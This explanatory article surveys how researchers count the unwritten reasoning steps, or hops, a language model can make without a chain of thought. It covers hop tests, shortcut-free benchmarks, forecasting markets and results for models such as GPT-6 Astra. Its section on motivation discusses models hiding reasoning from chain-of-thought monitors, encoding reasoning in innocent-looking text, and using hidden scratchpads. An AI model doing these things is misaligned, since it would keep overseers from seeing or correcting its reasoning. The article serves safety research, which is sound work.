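# Measuring a Language Model's Unwritten Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought Steps

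## What does it mean to measure a forward pass in reasoning steps?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a difficult question at once, or it can first write out its working, which is usually called a chain of thought (CoT). Quanta Magazine (2024) traces the technique to 2022, when a team at Google found that models could solve many problems that had seemed beyond them when asked for a step-by-step solution. By January 2026, developers were training their most advanced models to reason this way before answering, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

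When a model answers without writing out any steps, it does all of its reasoning inside the network, as arithmetic on lists of numbers that nobody can read as text. Researchers call this latent reasoning. One way to measure how much of it a model can do is to count the written steps it replaces.

### Tokens, layers and passes

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, attention blocks carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and feed-forward blocks transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass,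 and it yields one output token. To write another token, the model adds the new one to its input and runs again.

Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result that first appears in the 20th layer can feed the 21st but never the 10th, whether at its own position or at a later one. If the model writes the result down, the written token enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on a point from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), that in a transformer the chain of thought is the only channel from later layers back to earlier ones.

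Some models run the same layers several times before producing each token. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, is one of them. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, notes that the repetition adds hidden computation before the next token, much as extra ordinary layers would. For these models, a "pass" has to mean all the computation between one token and the next.

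### One question answered two ways

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the example question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it takes two facts. A model allowed to write out its reasoning can first write that the performer is John Lennon. With his name in the text, the model only has to look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. Each lookup is a hop, and "John Lennon", the intermediate answer that joins the two hops, is the bridge entity.

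A model that must answer immediately has to identify Lennon, keep him in its vectors and look up his spouse before it emits the first token of the answer. The order in which the layers store these facts matters. If the fact about the performer is in the 10th block of layers and the fact about the spouse is in the 20th, the model can look up one after the other. If the positions are reversed, the model identifies Lennon only after the pass has gone through the block that links him to Ono. Balesni and his co-authors point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, and somewhat more if the network stores some facts twice.

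There is evidence that networks at least sometimes work in this staged way. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and looked inside the network for signs of the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder. They found substantial evidence for the first hop and only moderate evidence for the second. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes later work in which early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers used it.

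A test of a model without written reasoning (a no-CoT test) has to ensure that the model writes nothing before its answer. Balesni and his co-authors told their models to answer "directly, without any other text before or after your answer". They also chose names of people and cities that are a single token each for one of the models, Llama 3, so that it produced its whole answer in one pass. In an informal test of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Subramani also checked that OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens on every sample, because reasoning written in an undisclosed scratchpad would otherwise be counted as unwritten.

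A wrong answer needs checking too, because the model may not know one of the facts. Balesni and his co-authors trained models on invented facts about marriages and birthplaces, then tested whether the models could recall each fact and whether they could combine two facts, with and without written steps. The models recalled the individual facts and mostly combined them well in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. The failure was therefore in combining the facts within the network.

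### Serial and parallel steps

The Imagine question is serial because the second lookup cannot start until the first has finished. The question "What is the sum of the years in which Lennon and Ono were born?" has three steps when written out, two lookups and an addition. Neither lookup depends on the other, however, so a network can do both at the same time and then add. The longest chain of dependent steps is therefore two.

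The gap between total work and the longest chain widens quickly as a computation grows. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but only three rounds if they are added in pairs, and in general *n* numbers need about log₂ *n* rounds. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors use this rule to calculate the depth of a network. A circuit is a diagram that breaks a computation into simple operations, and they define depth as the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. This is roughly the time the computation would take with unlimited processors. By this measure, a transformer does a lot of parallel work in a forward pass and rather little serial work.

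Li, Liu and colleagues formalize this intuition in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They build on an earlier result that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are, informally, problems that a very shallow circuit can solve however long the input. Mathematicians widely believe, but have not proved, that tracking five objects through a long list of shuffles is outside that class. Li and colleagues prove that the same transformer can solve the shuffling problem if it may write a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. In their experiments, writing steps also greatly improved performance on tasks that resist parallel computation, especially for models with few layers.

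### The unit

The literature has no settled name for the number of written steps that a model can do without. The term "step equivalent" and the general definition that follows are this reference's own.

Take a family of tasks *F* whose items have a known number of steps *k*, such as chains of facts with *k* lookups. Let *A*(*k*) be the share of *k*-step items that the model answers correctly with no written reasoning, and choose a success rate *r*. The model's capacity is then

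*K*(*F*, *r*) = the largest *k* for which *A*(*k*) ≥ *r*.

If a model gets 70% of two-hop questions and 30% of three-hop questions right, and does no better than 30% on longer ones, its capacity is two hops at *r* = 50% and at least three at *r* = 25%. The statement that a model "can do two steps in its head" has no definite meaning without the family, the rate and the size of a step.

The measured capacity can depend heavily on the question family. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that the best models reached 80% on two-hop questions when the bridge entity was a country and 5% when it was a year. At a 50% threshold, the same models have a capacity of at least two hops for countries and less than two for years.

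The choice of *r* also affects the measurement. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) reports results for MathGLM-100M, a small model that, without written steps, multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time and two five-digit numbers 56% of the time. It passes both sizes at *r* = 50% but only the four-digit size at *r* = 75%. In the paper's format for written solutions, the five-digit problem takes 74 tokens of working and the four-digit problem takes 46.

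What counts as a step is also ambiguous. In that format, the working for 12 × 34 consists of two partial products, 48 and 360, whose sum is the answer. Someone working on paper might count two steps, or three with the addition. If each token counts as a step, there are six, because each of the five digits and the plus sign is a separate token. Chains of facts have a similar but smaller ambiguity. The Imagine question involves two lookups but only one intermediate result, so it could count as a one-step or a two-step problem. The usual convention is to count lookups, but Subramani warns that the hop labels on his own charts may be off by one.

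### Three ways of counting

The most direct method is to count hops. The tester builds questions from chains with a known number of hops, then lengthens the chains until accuracy falls below *r*. Using this method, Subramani roughly estimates four to five hops for GPT-6 Astra and two to three for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because each hop depends on the one before, the number of hops approximates the number of serial steps, unless the model has a shortcut, such as a memorised link from the first item to the last.

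Most tasks do not divide into equal steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors, instead measures a task by how much another model writes to solve it. OpenAI's o3-mini attempts each question eight times with written reasoning, and the question's length is the fewest reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. The researchers then fit a curve to the tested model's no-CoT success at different lengths and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. This length, the reasoning-token horizon, is about 1,500 tokens for GPT-5.5. It can be measured on far more kinds of task than a hop count can. But it depends on how wordy o3-mini is, and a terser reference model would give a smaller number for the same performance. It also doesn't show that the tested model went through anything like the steps that o3-mini wrote.

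A different approach is to train the written steps away and see whether accuracy survives. Deng and his co-authors first train a model to write a full solution *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ to a problem *x*, followed by the answer *y*. They then delete tokens from the front of the solution, a few at a time, and go on training. After *s* deletions the model is learning to minimise

−log *P*(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*),

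and once *s* reaches *m* it must go straight from problem to answer. Pace matters: in their tests on seven-digit multiplication, deleting 16 tokens per round of training worked less well than deleting eight.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, a model of 117 million parameters, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy after all 246 tokens of its written working were removed. The same model trained only on problems and answers got none right. A no-CoT score therefore depends on a model's training as well as its architecture, and a model trained in the ordinary way may score well below what its architecture allows.

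The result still does not mean that the model performs 246 serial steps in one forward pass. Many of the partial products in a long multiplication are independent, so the model could compute them in parallel. The answer is also about 19 tokens long, and the model generates each token in a separate pass that can use the earlier digits. The results on smaller problems also complicate the definition of *K*. Accuracy was 100% for four-digit numbers, 95% for five and seven digits, and 99% for nine. At *r* = 97%, the model would pass at nine digits but fail at five, so a tester should report accuracy at every length tested, not only the longest length that passes.

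On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the method lowered accuracy from 41% to 30% for GPT-2 Small and from 68% to 51% for the much larger Mistral 7B, although the written reasoning it removed had a median length of only 24 tokens. By the strict standard of no lost accuracy, neither model had learned to do without those 24 tokens. In multiplication, GPT-2 Small had kept nearly all the benefit of ten times as many tokens without writing them.

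### Similar names for other quantities

Several existing terms sound like the step equivalent but measure something else. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the "reasoning horizon" is the point in a written chain after which further tokens do not help produce the answer. The "latent horizon" in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) concerns how well a model's hidden states predict the reasoning it is about to write. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) uses the closest term, "latent reasoning capacity", which it ties to the number of layers without specifying a task family or a success rate.

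A step count is most easily confused with opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of dependent operations a system can perform without passing through readable text. Depth can be calculated from the system's design, without test questions. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a version that a developer can calculate before training. They present it as a complement to no-CoT tests. A step count measures how much of that depth a trained model uses on a particular kind of problem.

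### Why anyone wants the number

Researchers study unwritten reasoning partly because it saves time. In the nine-digit multiplication experiment, the model that skipped written reasoning ran 11 times faster. Most of the recent work, however, comes from people concerned with overseeing AI systems. Developers can read a model's chain of thought, or have another model read it, and look for signs of deception or a harmful plan. This works best if, as Korbak and his co-authors put it, "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". Counting unwritten steps is a way to find out how hard a task must be before a model has to write out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk by one of those co-authors, adds that when a task does not require written reasoning, the reasoning a model writes anyway may be a mere performance.

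Balesni and his co-authors studied two-hop questions because, if models could not combine even two facts without writing, the longer reasoning behind a serious harm would probably have to appear in the text too. Given their mixed results, they doubt that such questions are a good enough stand-in, and they recommend testing directly whether a monitor catches models that misbehave during realistic tasks. Ward and colleagues nonetheless want AI companies to track no-CoT performance as a lower bound on the reasoning a model could hide from someone reading its text. They do not claim that current models are hiding anything. No-CoT performance is only a lower bound partly because models that normally reason in text are not used to working without it, and partly because a model might learn to encode its reasoning in text that looks innocent.

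## How are hops counted, and how many can current models make?

When a model has to recall the facts from memory, researchers' estimates rise from fewer than two hops for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, to two for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and four or five for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are not directly comparable because the testers used different questions and different standards of success.

### The test procedure

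The tester builds the chains from facts the model has already learned. For example, a chessboard has 64 squares, and the element with atomic number 64 is gadolinium. These facts give the two-hop question "Which element's atomic number is the number of squares on a chessboard?" Asking for the year chemists discovered that element adds a third hop.

The tester also asks about each link separately, to rule out gaps in the model's knowledge, and asks the full questions with written reasoning allowed, to get a ceiling on accuracy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who built a hop test around January 2026, ran both checks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It got 99.7% of the single links right and 96.8% of the full chains. He reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that they were the model's, not mistakes in his answer key. If errors were independent, a model that gets 99.7% of single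 links right would get all three links in a chain right about 99% of the time. Gaps in knowledge could therefore explain only a tiny part of a large drop in accuracy when the model has to answer without written reasoning.

To prevent written reasoning, testers usually tell the model to answer immediately and put solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) in which the answer comes straight after the question. Greenblatt found that 20 examples greatly reduced how often Gemini models reasoned before answering. He counted a reply as wrong if anything came before the answer, apart from a few stock phrases such as "the answer is".

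A model can reason in a hidden scratchpad even when its reply shows no reasoning, so the tester also checks that the developer's interface reports zero reasoning tokens, as Subramani did with Astra. As a second check, the tester can include very hard questions. If the model starts solving chains that nobody expects it to solve without writing, it is probably using hidden reasoning.

Some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose that pure guessing succeeds at a rate *g*, and that the model really works out a share *p* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

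*A* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*g*, which gives *p* = (*A* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

The correction matters most when there are few possible answers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a two-hop test with a guessing rate of 33.3%, on which the best models scored about 50%. The formula reduces that score to 25%. Greenblatt's questions are open-ended, and he chose them so that always giving the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time. He tried to apply the same rule to the intermediate answers, because a model that can guess the bridge entity has one fewer hop to make.

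With these checks in place, the tester adds hops until accuracy is no better than *g*. That number of hops is worth reporting alongside the capacity *K*(*F*, *r*), because a model that scores below 50% on three-hop questions may still solve a third of them, or it may solve none.

### Chains of facts from memory

In earlier work, some questions about real-world facts had shortcuts. Invented facts avoid that problem, but Balesni and colleagues found that models combined facts learned in later training much less successfully than facts from their original training. Greenblatt therefore used real facts in his test and tried to join ones that rarely appear together.

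Each chain begins with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a well-known person died, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. Other first questions are trivia that Opus 4.5 wrote. A template then turns that number into another question, such as which state was the *n*th to join the Union, which element has atomic number *n*, or who won a certain Nobel Prize or Academy Award in 1900 + *n*. More links can follow, from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from a prizewinner to the year or day of the month they were born.

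The following questions, slightly reworded, show how the chains grow.

| Hops | Example |
|---|---|
| 2 | Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 + (the atomic number of rubidium)? |
| 3 | In what year was the Best Actress winner for a film of the year 1900 + (the atomic number of gold) born? |
| 4 | Which element's atomic number is the day of the month on which the literature laureate of the year 1900 + (the atomic number of magnesium) was born? |

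Greenblatt counts only the lookups as hops. Adding 1900 to a number is also an operation the network has to perform, but it does not raise the hop count.

Greenblatt excluded Miss America winners from the birthday questions because models do not reliably give their correct birth dates. He also avoided using the same type of link twice in a chain, which rules out questions such as "What element has the atomic number of oxygen?" He tried to keep out phrases so familiar that the model hardly has to look anything up. For example, "the 17th US president" appears so often next to the name Andrew Johnson that a network may treat the phrase as another name for him. A question about the 17th president's birthday would then contain one real hop, although it looks like two.

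He reported the following scores for three of the models he tested.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini and Opus 4 figures come from prompts with filler tokens, a count from 1 to 300 that gives the model more positions to compute in. Without filler tokens, Gemini scored 46% and 18%.

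At a success rate of 50%, Gemini 3 Pro therefore has a capacity of two hops on this family of questions, while Opus 4 and GPT-4 have less than two. At 25%, Gemini reaches three hops and Opus 4 reaches two. GPT-4's score on three-hop questions is within the range that guessing could produce, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4 can make a third hop. Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, even though it knew nearly all the single facts.

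Scores fall faster as questions get longer than they would if each hop carried the same risk of failure. Gemini's three-hop score is 57% of its two-hop score. If its score fell by the same proportion again, it would still get about 19% of four-hop questions right, well above the guessing rate. Its actual score was lower, which suggests something closer to a limit on the number of hops than a steady accumulation of errors. This comparison is rough, because the longer questions use a different mix of templates and might contain harder links.

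A question's difficulty also depends on much more than the number of hops. Gemini correctly gave the motto of the Nth state to join the Union, where N is the atomic number of selenium, but failed when rhodium replaced selenium. Greenblatt listed ten three-hop questions that Gemini got right and ten that it got wrong, and saw no strong pattern.

He also tried two-hop questions limited to facts he expected to be more prominent in the models' memory. Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, which would raise its capacity at *r* = 50% to two hops, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes Gemini's drop to its being unusually good at recalling award winners, who did not feature in the easier set. Changing which facts the questions used closed nearly the whole gap between the two models, and he acknowledges that his main dataset has limited variety.

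The Gemini results are less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt used it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, and wrote the beginning of the model's reply himself so that it would go straight to the answer. If OpenRouter returned any reasoning, he marked the reply as wrong. This unusual format may have lowered Gemini's scores. But the scores could be too high if the model sometimes reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text. He put the chance of a significant overestimate from this cause at a bit less than 10%. Gemini did poorly on the four-hop questions, as one would expect if it was not writing out any reasoning. He also limited replies to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and found that a much higher limit made no substantial difference.

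### Gao's forecast questions

Greenblatt also used his tests to judge a prediction from January 2023. Leo Gao, a machine learning researcher, had suggested that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He posted two questions about this on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with play money. The easier one, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, asks whether, by the start of 2026, a model will be able to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Gao asked people not to post the answer, to keep it out of later models' training data.

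This takes two parallel lookups and an addition, as does the sum of Lennon's and Ono's birth years. Gao's harder question needs a longer chain. The model has to add Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube before it can look up the element with that atomic number.

Gao's rules for the easier question allow instructions and most other kinds of prompting, but the model may not write out even "X + Y" before the answer. The rules also exclude models trained on this kind of combination and prompts that contain examples of it. Gao explained in the discussion that he was interested in the general skill. He reasoned that a model that can recall facts 99% of the time and add 99% of the time should get about 98% of such sums right. He would accept 96%, but he thought a score of only 70% would mean something was wrong.

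An early success with Google's Gemini shows why he wanted a general standard. A user reported that Gemini had answered the uranium question correctly and had also handled gold and Einstein. Another comment then gave a similar pair of facts on which Gemini was far off. Later, when someone reported that GPT-5.1 Instant could answer the original question, another user asked for evidence that it had not done some brief hidden reasoning first.

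Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts, with no examples in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro matched that with 20 examples. On a wider set of similar sums, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with a plain prompt and 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. Adding ten examples to the repeats raised its score to 85.7%. Gemini scored 89.0% with examples and filler tokens.

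The perfect score on one question is consistent with the lower score on similar ones. Greenblatt pointed out in the discussion that some questions in any set are easier than others, and that a model tends to give the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. The 128 attempts are therefore much weaker evidence than 128 different questions would be.

On the harder question, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time, while Gemini was right 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without them. On a wider set of questions of the same form, Gemini scored 36.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3%. Greenblatt attributes Gemini's higher score on the single question partly to the cube, whose number of faces is small and easy to recall.

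Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to "yes". Opus 4.5 answered the easier question as written, without the examples that Gao's rules prohibit. But the best scores on similar sums were about seven percentage points below the 96% that Gao had said he would accept. For the harder question, the only evidence is a single model that answered correctly most of the time under a carefully arranged prompt. Greenblatt thought that the original market probably did not allow few-shot examples, although he found another way to stop Gemini from reasoning on that question.

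Traders once put the chance of a "yes" on the easier question at 90%. In September 2026, Subramani noted that one of Gao's markets was still at 68% months after its deadline. He did not remember any compelling evidence that a model before Astra had succeeded, though he added that it may be hard to stop Claude models from reasoning.

### Chains with the facts in the prompt

A model that fails a question about rhodium and state mottos may be unable to make three dependent steps or to retrieve the right facts. Greenblatt separated these possibilities by giving Opus 4.5 a prompt with a table of every possible link for each hop. The table for the Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, matched years with winners and left out years in which several people shared the prize. Instead of recalling facts, the model only had to find an entry, read the value next to it and look up that value in the next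 table.

When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. On two-hop questions from memory, it had scored lower than Opus 4, which got 31%. So Opus 4.5 can make at least four dependent steps without writing them out, if each is a simple match between pieces of text. It recalled facts almost perfectly when asked about one at a time, so its trouble with remembered facts must come largely from retrieving them in the middle of a chain.

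Even this simpler skill does not appear automatically in a language model. The two-hop test in *Physics of Language Models* gives the model a text containing people's birth years, and the model has to follow a link from one person to another to find the right year. The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens of general text. Nearly all of them stayed within five percentage points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Changing the wording, the answer format or the kind of fact made no real difference. This result applies to general training at that scale. Small models trained specifically on chains can go much further, and some of the looped models in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*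 (2026) solved chains of 25 hops, the longest in the test.

Ward and his colleagues assembled a large set of no-CoT tests that includes a task called n-hop lookup, which they group with abstract reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 63% on this task. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported that Astra scored 100% on 1,000 questions, with chains of up to ten hops.

GPT-5.5's 63% is an average over all the problem lengths in the task, so it does not translate directly into a number of hops. If all lengths from one to ten hops were equally common, a model could get about that score by solving nearly every problem up to six hops and none beyond, or by becoming gradually less accurate as problems got longer. Astra's score shows only that its capacity on this task is at least ten hops at any success rate, because the test has no problems long enough to show where it would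 fail.

The researchers also tested the two models under different conditions. They sampled eight answers per question from GPT-5.5, with its reasoning setting at "none". They took one answer per question from Astra, with its reasoning setting at "low", and used a new system prompt that told it to give the answer as its first token. In a related set of runs with Astra, the interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the roughly 71,000 samples. The tester who ran Astra does not think the new prompt harms the comparison. But it helped keep Astra from reasoning, and GPT-5.5 did not get it, so it could explain some of the 37-point difference. The prompt is unlikely to explain how Astra completed ten-hop chains without any errors.

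### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Subramani's study is the main evidence on how many remembered facts Astra can link. He wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and gave each one to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, for 540 samples per model. He instructed the models not to reason and to begin with the answer.

One question asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the English name of the grain used to make sake. Astra answered it correctly every time and Sol never did. In a longer version, the model has to identify a country from a description of its flag, then the country's national alcoholic drink, then the grain. Astra was still right every time, while Sol was right 5% of the time. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

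Astra had clear limits too. The longest chain in Subramani's published examples goes from Albert Einstein's birthplace to a river, a capital city and the inventor its airport is named after. The number of letters in the inventor's surname is then used to find an element. Astra got this question right 20% of the time. Astra and Sol both failed completely on a puzzle that required them to work out a cipher from one example and decode a new message. Subramani takes these failures and the zero token counts as evidence that Astra was not reasoning in secret, since a model with a hidden scratchpad should have done better.

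Subramani's rough estimate of four to five hops for Astra and two to three for Sol applies to questions where at least one hop needs a somewhat rare fact. He describes his study as less systematic than Ward and colleagues' work, and suggests that others add error bars and test more models. If a model answers a prompt correctly in 20 out of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate on that prompt is probably above 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But repeated attempts at one prompt are almost no help in predicting how the model would do on other questions. The study used 24 prompts, which Subramani chose by hand. He presents in detail the seven he found most instructive, and Sol does badly on all of them.

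Another problem is that Subramani thinks the hop labels on his charts may be one too low. The longer sake question shows how easily counts can differ. Getting from the flag to the physicist takes four lookups, through the country, the drink and the grain. The model also has to extract the first three letters of a word, which makes five steps if spelling counts as one. By the same method, the shorter version has two lookups, or three steps with the spelling. Sol's complete failure on the shorter version fits poorly with an estimate of two to three hops, unless the spelling step is harder than an ordinary lookup or that question is unusually difficult for Sol.

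The difference between the two models is too large to be explained by these doubts about the scale. Subramani asked both models the same questions, so a labelling mistake would shift both counts in the same direction. He suspects that Astra's looped architecture explains part of the difference. He had also wondered whether OpenAI had trained Astra on the problems in earlier no-CoT tests, but found this less likely after it answered questions he had just made up. But a new question can still contain a familiar connection, and he accepts that Astra may have answered some of them without working through every step.

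## Do memorised answers inflate the count?

Memorised answers can inflate the count, sometimes by a large factor. A question that takes a person two lookups may take a model one lookup or a good guess, but a tester who counts hops will still credit the model with two. Yang, Kassner and colleagues designed a two-hop test to exclude such cases and found that shortcuts raised scores about threefold. Some models still did well on the stricter questions, so memorised answers cannot fully explain their performance. A test can also give too low a count, because a model may have stored two facts in a form that it cannot chain.

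### Ways to skip a hop

A model can learn a shortcut from texts that mention both ends of a chain. Articles about the song "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so a model trained on them can connect the title directly with her name. It can then name the performer's spouse in one step, without identifying John Lennon.

A model can also do well by giving the most common answer of the right type. Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country. Johansson is also American, so her name and the answer appear together in many texts. A model that has not learned her birth year could still answer correctly for either reason.

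A model can sometimes answer a question correctly from only part of it. Balesni and colleagues checked for this in a set of questions about real people and organisations, such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" They gave the model shortened versions that left out either the band or the link to its record label. They dropped any question the model still answered correctly.

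Other phrases look like a hop but work as a name, like "17th US president" in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. The boundary is not sharp. "The element with atomic number 1" is probably almost another name for hydrogen, while the same phrase with 71 probably requires a lookup. Two questions built from one template can therefore need different numbers of steps.

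Finally, the test question may have been in the training data, which researchers call contamination. To prevent this, Greenblatt removed the answer to Gao's question and the questions he had modelled on it from his public code, and asked anyone who regenerated those questions not to publish them. But his post includes dozens of questions from his main test, without answers, and the program that generates them is public. Some of this material may be in the training data of models trained after January 2026, so new questions would be a safer test for them.

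Suppose half the questions in a two-hop test have such a shortcut. The model gets 70% of those right, but only 20% of the questions that need both hops, so its overall score is 45%. If the tester requires a success rate of *r* = 40%, they would report a capacity of two hops, even though the model fails four out of five questions that need both.

### Questions without a known shortcut

Yang, Kassner and colleagues called their test set SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". To build it, they searched about 4.8 billion documents for any that mentioned both the first item in a chain and the answer, and excluded pairs that might have appeared together in training. They also removed questions that models could guess. When they applied the same standards to an older test set, they found that about 85% of its questions allowed shortcuts.

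They then tested 41 models available in 2024. They also asked about each fact separately, and calculated how often a model that knew both facts answered the two-hop question correctly. They call this share latent composability. The best models' latent composability was 80% for chains through a country and 5% for chains through a year. In the Johansson example, a model could know her birth year and who hosted the Olympics that year, and still have only about a one in 20 chance of combining the two facts. The models did much better when they could write out their reasoning.

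The score for countries is good evidence that 2024 models could make two hops without a memorised link between the ends. It isn't conclusive, because developers keep the training data of most leading models secret, and a search of public documents can miss texts those models were trained on. Balesni and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about how much of the success in such tests comes from memory, because they consider text on this scale so hard to filter.

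The filter may also remove questions that have no working shortcut, because two names can appear in the same long document without the model learning any connection between them. The remaining pairs are likely to involve less famous people and places, which could make the questions harder. Part of the threefold difference may therefore come from the obscurity of the facts rather than the loss of shortcuts. Checking that the model knows both facts reduces this problem, but a model may recall an obscure fact when asked directly and still fail to retrieve it in the middle of a chain.

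Later models seem to have improved on the kind of chain that was hardest in 2024. Many of Greenblatt's two-hop questions go through a number that stands for a year, such as the one about the literature prize and the atomic number of rubidium, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of his two-hop questions right. This is only loosely comparable with the SOCRATES results, because the two tests use different facts and Gemini 3 Pro was given filler tokens. Greenblatt also relied on his choice of templates to keep the facts unrelated, and does not describe any search of training documents. Still, few texts are likely to mention both rubidium and a winner of the literature prize. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that he expected to be reasonably good at guessing, did very badly on the two-hop questions, which suggests that guessing does not raise scores much.

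### Signs of the bridge entity

Another approach is to look inside the network for the intermediate answer. If a model goes straight from "Superstition" to the name of Stevie Wonder's mother, there may be no trace of Wonder. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for such traces in three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, using 45,595 two-hop prompts that combined facts in 52 ways.

To test for the first hop, they took the vector at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into probabilities for the next word, as if the network had no more layers. They recorded the probability of the first token of Wonder's name, then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", a song by someone else, and measured it again. If the model identifies the singer, Wonder's name should be more probable with "Superstition" in the prompt. By chance, it would be more probable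 half the time.

To test the second hop, the researchers adjusted the same vector slightly in the direction that made Wonder's name more probable. They then checked whether the model's answer to the two-hop prompt became more like its answer to the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If the model was using Wonder's identity to find the answer, this should happen more than half the time.

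The table gives the best result at any layer for each model.

| Result | Chance | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of the first hop | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Signs of the second hop | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Signs of both | 25% | 46% | 43% | 45% |

The measurements detect small changes in the expected direction, and the researchers did not require the two-hop pathway to determine the answer, so these percentages do not mean that the models solved 45% of the questions by making two hops. However, the researchers looked at one layer at a time and could have missed a process spread over several layers, so they regard their results as a possible lower bound.

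The evidence varied greatly by type of question. It was strong for both hops in up to 23% of types, including questions that asked for a country's national anthem and identified the country by its president. Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity, but no better at using it to find the answer. A larger Llama 2 model's higher score on two-hop questions therefore doesn't establish that it is better at chaining facts.

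Yang, Kassner and colleagues later found that the bridge entity appeared inside the network more often on the kinds of SOCRATES question that models were better at composing. This supports the view that the high scores for countries come from real intermediate steps. However, a network can use a shortcut and a two-hop route at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues, cited by Balesni and colleagues, traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and found true two-hop circuits alongside shortcut circuits. A correct answer to a question with a possible shortcut is therefore unreliable evidence of two hops, even though the model may have made both.

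### Invented facts

A tester can rule out memorised answers by inventing the facts. In the main experiment by Balesni and colleagues, one fictional person, Russ, is married to another, Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers made 693 such chains and trained four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. For 450 chains, the training material included answers to the two-hop question, with and without written steps, so the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models saw only the individual facts, each in 30 wordings.

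As the first section described, the models did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. Accuracy can hide partial success, so the researchers also measured the probability that Llama and another open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to the right answer. It was about the same as the probability they gave to randomly shuffled answers.

The layers in which a network stores its facts do not explain this failure. The researchers trained the marriages into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, so every pair of facts was in the right order, but the model still failed. They also trained the network to represent the bridge entity in its tenth block of layers. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

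Other combinations of facts gave better results.

| First fact | Second fact | Where the model saw them | Result without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
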